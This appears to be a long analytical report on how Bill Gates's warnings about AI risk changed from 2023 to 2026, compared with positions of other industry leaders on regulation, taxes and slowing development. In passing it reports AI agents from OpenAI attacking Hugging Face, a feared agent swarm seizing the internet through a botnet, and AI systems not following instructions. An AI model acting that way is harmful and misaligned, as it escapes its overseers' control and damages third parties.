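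This forecast is gloomy but easy to exaggerate. A net negative outcome is one where the harms outweigh the benefits, which could happen without anything close to extinction. The forecast also assumes that governments do not change course, and Gates still believed that the payoff would be "phenomenal" if they got it right. In 2023 he had thought that people could manage AI's risks and probably would. By August 2026 he still thought they could, but no longer thought it likely that they would.

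### New institutions

Gates's first and largest proposal was for each country to create a body that could set AI priorities across government departments. A labour ministry may understand AI's effects on employment but not on security, and a competition regulator may understand monopolies but not AI's effects on children. He compared the task to the reorganisation of the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although that reorganisation aimed to improve only national security. As a first step, national leaders would regularly bring together economists, technologists, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions were failing and what new powers they needed.

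He also wanted an international organisation that borrowed from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He did not specify which part of each he would copy, and the three work differently. Nuclear inspectors check a country's material against what it has declared, which for AI might mean counting chips. Aviation authorities accept each other's safety certificates if they meet common standards. Under a similar system for AI, a model that one country had tested properly would not need testing everywhere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dates for giving up chemicals that destroy ozone, and limited trade in them with countries that had not joined. A similar rule for AI chips would give reluctant governments a reason to join.

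Gates accepted that building all this would take years, and the world may not have many. He therefore asked the countries that host the leading developers, or control the supply of chips, to begin agreeing on shared norms straight away. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. If governments had begun on the day of Gates's essay and worked at the same speed, an AI agency would open in about April 2030. The nuclear agency did not get broad inspection powers until the 1970s.

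Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had called the fear of superintelligence a "Frankenstein complex" in 2015, told ABC News that Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". He thought America needed better policies from its existing agencies rather than new agencies. Existing agencies could act sooner than new ones, but they would still need somebody to settle disputes between them, which is the problem behind Gates's complaint about "bureaucratic fiefdoms".

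Etzioni also saw a contradiction between slowing AI until new institutions exist and Gates's statement that "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly." Hutchinson reports both remarks, but they do not conflict. In the quoted statement, Gates was urging governments to build institutions quickly, which is compatible with wanting AI to advance more slowly.

Gates wanted whatever body does the work to have real powers. An order that Trump signed in June invited companies to let the government test their strongest models in the 30 days before release, but it ruled out requiring a licence. Gates asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what they would do if a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he told GeekWire. His own plan for compulsory monitoring does set a threshold, the ability to design molecules, but he has said less about what testers should do when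 a model crosses it.

### Work only for people

Gates's second proposal was to set aside some work as "Human Reserved", even when machines could do it. He compared this to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. One reason he gave was the care his father received before dying of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. The carers often knew that his father was hungry when he couldn't tell them. Gates also wrote that a robot could tell a patient that a disease was incurable, but "it shouldn't".

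The other reason is economic. A 55-year-old who has always worked in construction may have no good alternative, so a country might let robots into the industry over decades instead of a few years. A job reserved for personal reasons might stay reserved for ever, but one reserved to protect today's builders should open to machines as those builders retire.

Gates admitted that he did not know who should decide, by what criteria, or how to stop companies from cheating. He also asked what would happen to trade if one country let robots make something and another did not. The answer probably depends on the job. Patients need care where they live, so foreign robots can't easily undercut a local carer. But an American firm forbidden to use AI for its accounts could lose its customers to a foreign firm that uses it.

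Gates had discussed with Claude how to raise the share of work reserved for humans to 40 per cent. Srugim presented this as a proposal to reserve up to 40 per cent of existing jobs, but GeekWire described it as an idea he was still thinking through, with shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the work around. The following calculations are this report's own. If total working hours fell to 40 per cent of their current level and everyone kept a job, a 40-hour week would become 16 hours. If earlier retirement also cut the workforce by a third, the remaining workers would each work 24 hours. Somebody on $20 an hour would then earn $480 a week instead of $800. Reserving jobs would keep people occupied, but they would need higher hourly wages or money from elsewhere to maintain their income.

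### Taxing robots and tokens

Part of that money could come from Gates's third proposal, a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. He had first suggested taxing robots nine years earlier. American employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot straight away, so the tax system encourages them to buy robots. Gates wanted to weaken that incentive and raise money for retraining and benefits. He accepted that the tax was inefficient, but thought a richer society could tolerate this to keep people employed.

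Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker losing a job to a $10-an-hour robot gives a rough idea of how large the tax would have to be. American payroll taxes, including the employer's and worker's shares, come to 15.3 per cent of most wages, or about $3.06 an hour here. A 31 per cent tax on the robot would replace that revenue, though not the worker's income tax. The employer would still save more than $8 an hour with the robot. To remove that saving, the tax would have to be about $11.50 an hour, more than the cost of the robot itself. A moderate tax would therefore raise useful revenue but save few jobs like this one, which fits Gates's claim that it would slow the rush away from human labour only "a little".

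Etzioni thought a tax on robots that replace workers made sense, but he compared taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes on a typewriter, because tokens and keystrokes measure effort rather than how many workers are replaced. This is a good objection, since a hospital that uses AI to double-check its doctors may use as many tokens as an insurer that has dismissed its clerks. Gates wanted to target the tax so that it did not slow down uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but officials would then have to decide which uses to exempt.

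Etzioni also feared that a tax on American tokens would drive customers to Chinese models and let competitors overtake America. Congress could reduce the loss of customers by taxing their use of AI wherever the model runs, much as a sales tax covers imported shoes. It would be harder to prevent competitors from overtaking America, because a tax large enough to slow AI noticeably would probably slow it more in America than elsewhere.

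CTV News expected many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration to resist the essay because they blamed "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. Gates also conceded that his past relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein might affect how much weight people gave his views, according to Tech Brew. That relationship has no bearing on whether his arguments are right. He was less convincing when he told Semafor he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy, because Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years.

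### What he said that autumn

Gates repeated his warnings in a series of interviews, and they can seem inconsistent when newspapers quote them separately. His remark about a billion deaths, made on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September, was about misuse. "The most dangerous thing right now is people with bad intent using AI," he said, according to Financial Express. When the interviewer asked whether AI was already out of control, he said no, because AI was not running millions of robots and people could still switch computers off.

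Members of Congress were then considering bills for an AI "kill switch". Gates did not think a switch would be enough, and wanted monitoring and records that would let the authorities understand what a system was doing. His reasoning is easier to see for misuse than for loss of control. A model that helps a criminal attack a power station may be working perfectly, so the company that could switch it off may see nothing wrong. Following Schmidt's advice to unplug AI would also require some way of knowing when to do it, which monitoring could provide.

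On 11 October Gates told CNN's *State of the Union* that AI "getting out of control" was still "years away". He expected "a lot of negative surprises" over the next year, mainly from criminals using AI for cyberattacks. He also said that talk of an imminent threat to humanity's existence can go "too far". Watson (2026), who is hostile to Gates, quotes the interview at length.

Two weeks later, The Observer published Gates's conversation with James Harding at the Royal Society in London. RBC-Ukraine reported that he saw a real threat of AI escaping human control before the next football World Cup, and that control and recursive self-improvement would become critical in three or four years. Vesti.bg's *Бил Гейтс с мрачно предупреждение* gave much the same account in Bulgarian. Both reports are translations, so they are better evidence of the timeframe he gave than of how likely he thought a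 loss of control was.

Gates's CNN and Royal Society remarks may be consistent, though they sound contradictory. The next World Cup begins in June 2030, more than three and a half years after he spoke, and something that might happen in three and a half years is "years away". He was reassuring people about next year in the CNN remark and warning them about the end of the decade in the other. His August remark about already "seeing lack of control" is harder to reconcile with his denial in September that AI was out of control. He seems to have meant in August that AI systems sometimes do not follow instructions, and in September that people can still stop them when that happens.

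His remarks about probability were less careful. Watson quotes him as telling CNN that the chance of a bioterrorist attack was "50 times the risk of a natural pandemic". If a natural pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, an invented but not absurd figure, the chance of an attack would be 100 per cent every year. He may have meant attacks of any size, or expected deaths, but without an explanation the number is not much use. A few days later Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, was more cautious. He gave more weight to AI's potential to help with bioweapons than to any other misuse, but said that the threat was "not yet realised".

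In an October interview with the *Decoder* podcast, Gates said he expected serious harm to jobs and digital security within two or three years, and a transition of about 20 years, according to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder*. On 4 November he told a Financial Times summit that a biological incident involving AI could be considerably worse than Covid. Báo Hà Tĩnh reported his complaint that international efforts were stuck because the White House would not act, and that the only question was how many bad events it would take to change its mind. This brought Gates close to agreeing with Schmidt, who had predicted in March that a tragedy might have to bring America and China together.

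### Would he slow AI down?

In August, Gates wrote that he would "likely support" a credible global slowdown but doubted that one would come, because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it were too strong. A month later, Financial Express reported that he had told NBC he would not support slowing AI development and instead wanted certain safety requirements to cover every AI system in the United States.

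He may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering a different question. Financial Express paraphrases his answer and does not specify whether the slowdown would be worldwide or only American. The distinction had mattered to him since at least 2023, when he told ABC News that if you pause only "the good guys", "you're probably hurting yourself", as Hutchinson recalled. If he was answering a different question, he opposed a slowdown by America alone both times and was willing to consider one that included China. His September LinkedIn post, in which he welcomed the extra time that slower growth would bring, also suggests that he did not object to slowness itself.

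His willingness doesn't commit him to much, since he offered to support a plan he thought would never arrive. His pessimism about a global slowdown is also in some tension with his hope for a global organisation, because the same incentives that make countries race will make them reluctant to admit inspectors.

According to Srugim, Gates told NBC that China would want to prevent bioterrorism and large attacks by non-government groups, and he thought the rest of the world would join limits on releasing dangerous models if America led. A government that refuses to slow its own laboratories may still support such limits to keep a pandemic weapon away from terrorists. This is a better reason to take part than any he offered in 2023. Interaksyon's *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026) quotes him telling Reuters that America, China and everyone else "magically" come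 together in films about an alien invasion. He hoped to meet Xi Jinping before the end of the year.

### 2023 and 2026 side by side

| Question | July 2023 | August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do past innovations show what to expect? | Yes, because "we have done it before" | No, analogies with their effects are misleading |
| What will happen to jobs? | About as much change as the personal computer brought | Many will disappear for good |
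| Who gains first in cybersecurity? | Defenders can keep up if they have the latest tools | Attackers are gaining faster than defenders can repair flaws |
| How serious is bioterrorism? | A brief mention | Possibly much worse than Covid |
| What about loss of control? | A question for later | Not yet, but possible before mid-2030 |
| What should governments do? | Adapt old laws, pass new ones and consider a global AI agency | Create national and global bodies, require monitoring, tax AI and reserve some jobs |
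| Should AI slow down? | No pause | Yes if a credible global plan existed; a later report has him opposed to slowing |
| What will probably happen? | People will manage the risks | A net negative outcome on the current course |

Gates still proposed a global agency and called for new laws, as he had in 2023. His views had changed most on how likely governments were to act in time and how soon they would need to act.

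Gates still used precedents. On the day of the CNN interview, he posted on X that society needs safeguards for AI "Just as we regulate planes, cars, and medicines". This is consistent with his calling analogies misleading, because he cited the three industries as models of what to do, not as evidence that people will do it. He also promised less than before, adding that safeguards "won't eliminate every harm".

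Planes and medicines are regulated more strictly than cars, the model he relied on in 2023. In America a carmaker certifies that its own new cars meet safety standards, and the government usually steps in afterwards if something is wrong. An aircraft manufacturer needs official approval before an airline can carry passengers in a new design, and a drug company needs it before selling a new medicine. Trump's June order ruled out that kind of approval for AI.

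## Former chiefs and sitting chief executives compared

In August 2026 Gates complained that few technology executives would admit in public how worried they were. Seventeen days after he published his essay, Dario Amodei, who was still running Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei's call counts against the theory that leaving office frees people to warn, and he was not the only sitting executive to speak up that month.

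### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, though at Anthropic people still supervised that work. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he took as a warning to every developer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

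He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow anything down. The second step would need the government to waive antitrust law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product resemble a cartel.

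Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Using them to learn how to make AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a better objection to the pause letter than the ones Gates and Schmidt made, because it implies that slowing down would become worthwhile at some later date. By 2026 Amodei considered the models very valuable for safety research, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

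On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a requirement to pace development more generally. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

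A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If a hypothetical company takes a year to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about a quarter longer. If AI cut that year to a month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. The company could not produce more than about four generations a year, however fast its research became. But the rule would fail if companies could present each improvement as a minor update, which is the "salami slices" problem again.

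Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence instead. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that Amodei gave no reason for believing it can be built safely, and wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Gates has come closer to answering that question, since he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide.

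### The other executives reply

Altman replied on the day the first essay appeared, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" in a post that Financial Express reprinted in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but did not specify a pace. OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. By December both companies had let evaluators in, though thezvi judged that neither had given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

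Altman's position on regulation has moved back and forth. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The two positions are compatible if the rules stop short of a licence, a point a regulator would want clarified. He has been clearer about the dangers. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he said he feared that an enemy might get superintelligence first, or that people might lose control of AI.

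Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei, arguing that nobody wants an agent that ignores their instructions and that companies are liable if their systems do harm, so each company has good reason to slow down when safety requires it (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months, and he wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Associated Press, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can".

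Zuckerberg is right that a company can act alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so too. But customers only punish faults that bother them, and a terrorist won't object to a model that helps him. Liability is supposed to cover harm to everyone else, but a bankrupt company can't pay for it. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone.

Zuckerberg also wanted companies to spend the "significant majority" of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. This would limit only the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement, so the work could still speed up as a company grew. A company that reserves 60 per cent of 100,000 chips for customers has 40,000 left for self-improvement. If it grows to 400,000 chips and keeps the same split, it has 160,000.

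Microsoft's two chiefs were closer to Amodei. Nadella wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it is helping humanity and under human control, in a post that Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* dates to the day after Amodei's essay. He welcomed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing", according to Hindustan Times' *'Can't be controlled by a handful'*, and announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. In June he had raised a more specific, commercial worry, that dominant AI providers could "hollow out entire industries", as Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*.

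Suleyman runs Microsoft's work on its own AI models. In a November 2025 essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. A month later he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its makers' control.

Pichai spent the week of the slowdown debate publicising Google's work on medicine, weather and education. The accompanying blog post warned of "missed use", a failure to apply AI where it would help, according to ANI's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant's AI efforts*. In October he told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that Google was "so committed to being at the frontier", though it had taken longer than usual to test its new model, Argon. He sounded more worried on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025,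 when he called the underlying risk of catastrophe "pretty high". He was optimistic anyway because he expected people to cooperate more as the danger grew, though climate change is a fairly good reason to doubt that they will.

Pichai's colleagues say more than he does. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, called AI "too important not to regulate" and wanted people to take existential risks seriously (Kanchwala, 2026, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*). In July, Hassabis had proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*).

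### Eight positions side by side

| | Worst outcome named | Likelihood | Binding regulation | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, formerly Microsoft | An event that kills a billion people (September 2026) | "Very high chance" of net harm on the current course (August 2026) | Yes, including compulsory monitoring (August 2026) | Likely yes, with a credible global plan (August 2026) |
| Schmidt, formerly Google | People lose control of self-improving AI and everyone dies (March 2025) | No figure | Licences for AI chips (March 2025) | No, stopping fails in a competitive market (April 2025) |
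| Nadella, Microsoft | Dominant AI providers hollow out industries (June 2026) | No figure | Backs evaluators and a code of conduct, without asking for a law (September 2026) | "Deliberate pacing" (September 2026) |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | A superintelligence that nobody can contain (November 2025) | No figure | Welcomes oversight in general terms (November 2025) | Would stop a system that might run away (December 2025) |
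| Pichai, Google | Catastrophe, when an interviewer raised it (June 2025) | Underlying risk "pretty high" (June 2025) | Yes, according to Manyika (October 2026) | Stays at the frontier, but tests longer (October 2026) |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | A few companies or governments hold all the power (August 2026) | No figure | Relies on liability and competition (September 2026) | Each company should decide for itself (September 2026) |
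| Altman, OpenAI | An enemy gets superintelligence first, or people lose control (July 2025) | No figure | Against approval before release (May 2025); his company wants mandatory rules (September 2026) | Yes, no pace specified (September 2026) |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism (September 2026) | 25% that things go very badly (September 2025); very low on the right path (September 2026) | Yes, a law with five elements (November 2026) | Yes, but no pause (November 2026) |

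Gates is close to Amodei on the last two questions in this table, while Schmidt opposes stopping more firmly than Nadella, who runs one of the world's largest companies, so the two former chiefs are not grouped at one end. Gates's own position on slowing has varied a little. In September he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that people should slow the development of the most powerful systems, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. That same month he opposed a slowdown on NBC, according to another report.

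The likelihood column has the fewest entries. Amodei is the only one of the eight with a number in it, and his two entries look inconsistent. At an Axios conference in September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent. A year later he told CNN that the chance of something going wrong was very low if the industry took the right path, according to Hindustan Times. The two statements can both hold because the second applies only to the right path. To use invented numbers, if the risk on the right path is 2 per cent and the industry has an even chance of taking it, the risk on the wrong path must be 48 per cent for the overall risk to be 25 per cent (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 48 = 25).

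An executive can truthfully reassure people about the right path while believing that the wrong one carries roughly even odds of disaster. Gates's "very high chance" refers to the current course and Amodei's "very low" to a better one, so both could be right.

### Are they more worried in private?

Gates told the New York Times that people who understand how quickly AI is improving are "very worried" in private. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which carried the interview, he said they tell each other, "Hey, man, don't say that," because it would hurt them when they raise their next trillion dollars. He made a broader claim to Axios, naming many of the industry's leaders and saying he didn't really know anybody who was not concerned.

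Gates is well placed to hear such concerns, as a founder of the industry who still advises Microsoft. But he had just written 6,000 words about the dangers of AI, and visitors may agree with a famous man out of politeness. "Concerned" is also a weak word. Zuckerberg, who delayed a model over safety, could call himself concerned without wanting anything that Gates wants.

Some evidence emerged within weeks. Altman said that pacing the frontier had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", a period that overlaps with the time when Gates was describing private conversations. The day before Amodei's essay, Cawley (2026) reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* that OpenAI's chief scientist also wanted AI development to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone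 by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and did not resign, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, according to NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...'*.

This supports Gates's claim that people inside the companies are worried. It is weaker support for his claim that they hide their worry, since they were expressing it on social media. He has most reason to suspect the quieter executives of hiding it, but nobody has shown what Pichai or Zuckerberg says in private.

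Documents could settle more of this than interviews can. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made years of its founders' emails public, and another case might do the same for board papers about risk. Evaluators who work inside a company and publish without its approval would hear what its staff say to each other. Sworn testimony is less reliable than it sounds. When Jensen Huang appeared before Congress late in 2026, he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall, according to thezvi.

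An anonymous survey would be cheaper. At a Yale gathering in June 2023, 42 per cent of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, CNN reported. Most of them ran companies such as retailers and drinks makers, so they were not the people Gates meant, and "could" may include even a remote chance. Asking senior staff at six AI companies to estimate the probability of that outcome would properly test what he said.

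### What the two men still own

Gates told the New York Times that he was uniquely placed to warn about AI, partly because the profit incentives of running a company no longer drive him. He no longer runs a company, but his investments still give him some profit incentive. Microsoft's proxy statement of October 2019, the last to list him as a director, reported that he held about 103 million shares, or roughly 1.3 per cent of the company. Microsoft has not published his holding since he left the board.

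The trust that manages the Gates Foundation's endowment sold about 17 million Microsoft shares in the third quarter of 2025 and had about 9.2 million left, worth some $4.8 billion, according to its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The foundation plans to spend its entire endowment by 2045, which requires selling assets, so the sale is not good evidence of its views on AI.

Gates has another financial interest in AI that gets less attention through TerraPower, the nuclear reactor company he founded and chairs. In January 2026 Meta agreed to help fund two of its reactors and took rights to the power from up to six more, largely to supply Meta's data centres. If AI grew more slowly, TerraPower would probably have fewer eager customers. His proposed tax on tokens would not help Microsoft either. Gates is therefore arguing at least slightly against his own financial interests,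 so it is hard to attribute his alarm to them.

Schmidt's business interests mostly align with his advice. Besides his stake in Anthropic and his rocket and data-centre companies, he chairs SandboxAQ, an AI business that began inside Alphabet. His drone company, Swift Beat, agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine on a large scale, according to President Zelensky's office. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in March 2025, recommended that America build more drones.

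Schmidt gave up his job at one company but now has money in much of what AI companies build or buy, so it is misleading to treat him as someone who has left the industry. His investments don't make his advice about drones wrong, and the war in Ukraine is a respectable argument for it.

### Incentives that come with the job

Duties to shareholders seem to explain some of the differences in the table. Nadella, Pichai and Zuckerberg run listed companies and have been milder than Amodei and Altman, whose companies were still private in September 2026. A careless sentence about extinction could quickly cost a listed company billions. But Zuckerberg is the least worried of the five, even though he has the least to fear from shareholders because he controls most of Meta's votes. Suleyman has also been franker than Nadella, though he too works for a listed company. Anthropic's planned stock market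 listing will be a better test, since it should show whether Amodei writes differently once he has public shareholders.

Gates attributed the difference to fund-raising. If fund-raising kept chief executives quiet, Anthropic should have been the quietest company in the industry that autumn, because it was preparing an enormous stock market listing. Instead, its chief executive was warning about swarms taking over the internet. Those warnings may also advertise the product, as Meyer said of the extinction statement. But if fund-raising can account for both silence and alarm, it doesn't do much to explain either.

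Trump voiced a related suspicion, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One reasonable answer to his question is that large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of this. The accusation fits some proposals badly. The Frontier Act, a bill before the House, would base its audits on a company's revenue and resources, so the heaviest burden should fall on companies like his.

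If an executive writes that his product might kill people, a future plaintiff could use the statement as evidence, but if he denies a danger that his own staff have documented, he may have misled investors. A cautious lawyer would recommend saying something vague, as most of the listed companies have done.

Warning about AI risk probably helps a company recruit. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic. Even so, a laboratory whose best researchers fear what they are building will struggle to keep them if its chief executive mocks their fears. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic talk about catastrophe more than a company whose engineers mostly work on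 search or advertising.

Former chiefs have fewer employees to please than sitting chief executives, and they speak to different audiences. Gates had already discussed AI with Trump and hoped to see Xi Jinping, according to Politis' *Ο Μπιλ Γκέιτς προειδοποιεί για την AI*. He wants presidents to act, which gives him a reason to sound urgent. Schmidt often speaks to investors and security officials, who want to know what to buy.

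Gates, who is 70, might also have been thinking of his reputation, which his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein had badly damaged. He withdrew from an AI conference in February 2026 and testified to a House committee for six hours in June, two months before he published his essay. A need for a new subject could explain the timing, but Claude Code and the attack on Hugging Face could explain it at least as well. He had also first voiced his worry about AI eleven years earlier, when his reputation was excellent.

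### Does leaving office free people to warn?

Of the eight, Schmidt best supports the claim. He dismissed the danger while he held office at Google and talked about unplugging machines afterwards. But he stopped advising Google in February 2020 and first gave that advice in October 2023. The gap of more than three and a half years, during which ChatGPT was released, weakens the case that his job had kept him quiet.

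Eric Horvitz stayed at Microsoft, but he moved in the same direction as Schmidt over roughly the same years, from confident remarks in 2015 to signing the extinction statement. Two people are a tiny sample, but the comparison suggests that much of Schmidt's change came from watching AI improve.

Gates fits the claim even less well, since he was calmer in 2023, after leaving Microsoft's board, than he had been while he sat on it. He mentions his freedom from profit incentives, but he was as free of them when he called the risks manageable as when he stopped calling them that.

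Amodei's tone changed while he held the same job. In January 2026 he was optimistic that people would get through the transition if AI leaders and governments were candid and took the threats more seriously, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September, he had told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Hassabis's position did not visibly change with his job. He called for a possible slowdown in July, while he still ran Google DeepMind, and supported Amodei's call for one in September, after he had become the company's chair.

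Alexandr Wang went in the opposite direction from Schmidt. In June 2025, three months after he, Schmidt and Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Wang's company, Scale AI, and hired him to lead its superintelligence work. Wang had advised countries not to race for superintelligence, but he was now trying to build it in the kind of laboratory that, according to the paper, rivals could be expected to sabotage. He could argue that Meta intends to sell products and has no plans to dominate the world.

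Wang kept warning people after he joined Meta, as his November 2026 post about the industry's "default path" shows. Two months earlier, Meta had told the public that each company could look after its own safety. Wang had not adopted Zuckerberg's opinions after joining, so either Meta tolerates disagreement or neither man saw any.

The claim fits employees better. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. Coxon published his warning as he resigned. A researcher can lose his job for embarrassing his employer, but a chief executive often decides what counts as embarrassing. People frightened by their work are also more likely to leave it, however, so some who resign and then warn would have been worried even if they had stayed. Hubinger's post shows that a senior researcher could say the same thing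 and stay, at least at Anthropic.

A person's work seems to predict which danger they stress better than it predicts how frightened they are. Gates has spent 25 years on infectious disease and poverty, and he fears an engineered pandemic and a world where the rich get the best tools. Schmidt has spent a decade advising and supplying the military, and his remedies involve China, deterrence and chips. Nadella sells software to companies and worries that they will lose their knowledge to a model provider other than Microsoft. Zuckerberg, whose company trails the leading laboratories, objects to a few of them holding power.

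The remedies also tend to suit the people proposing them. Amodei's proposed law would require several things that Anthropic already does, and Nadella wants customers to own models that they could run on Microsoft's computers. Gates is a partial exception, since slower growth and a tax on tokens would cost him money. Most of the leaders have also become more alarmed since 2023, whatever job they held, and their obvious common experience is watching the same AI systems improve.
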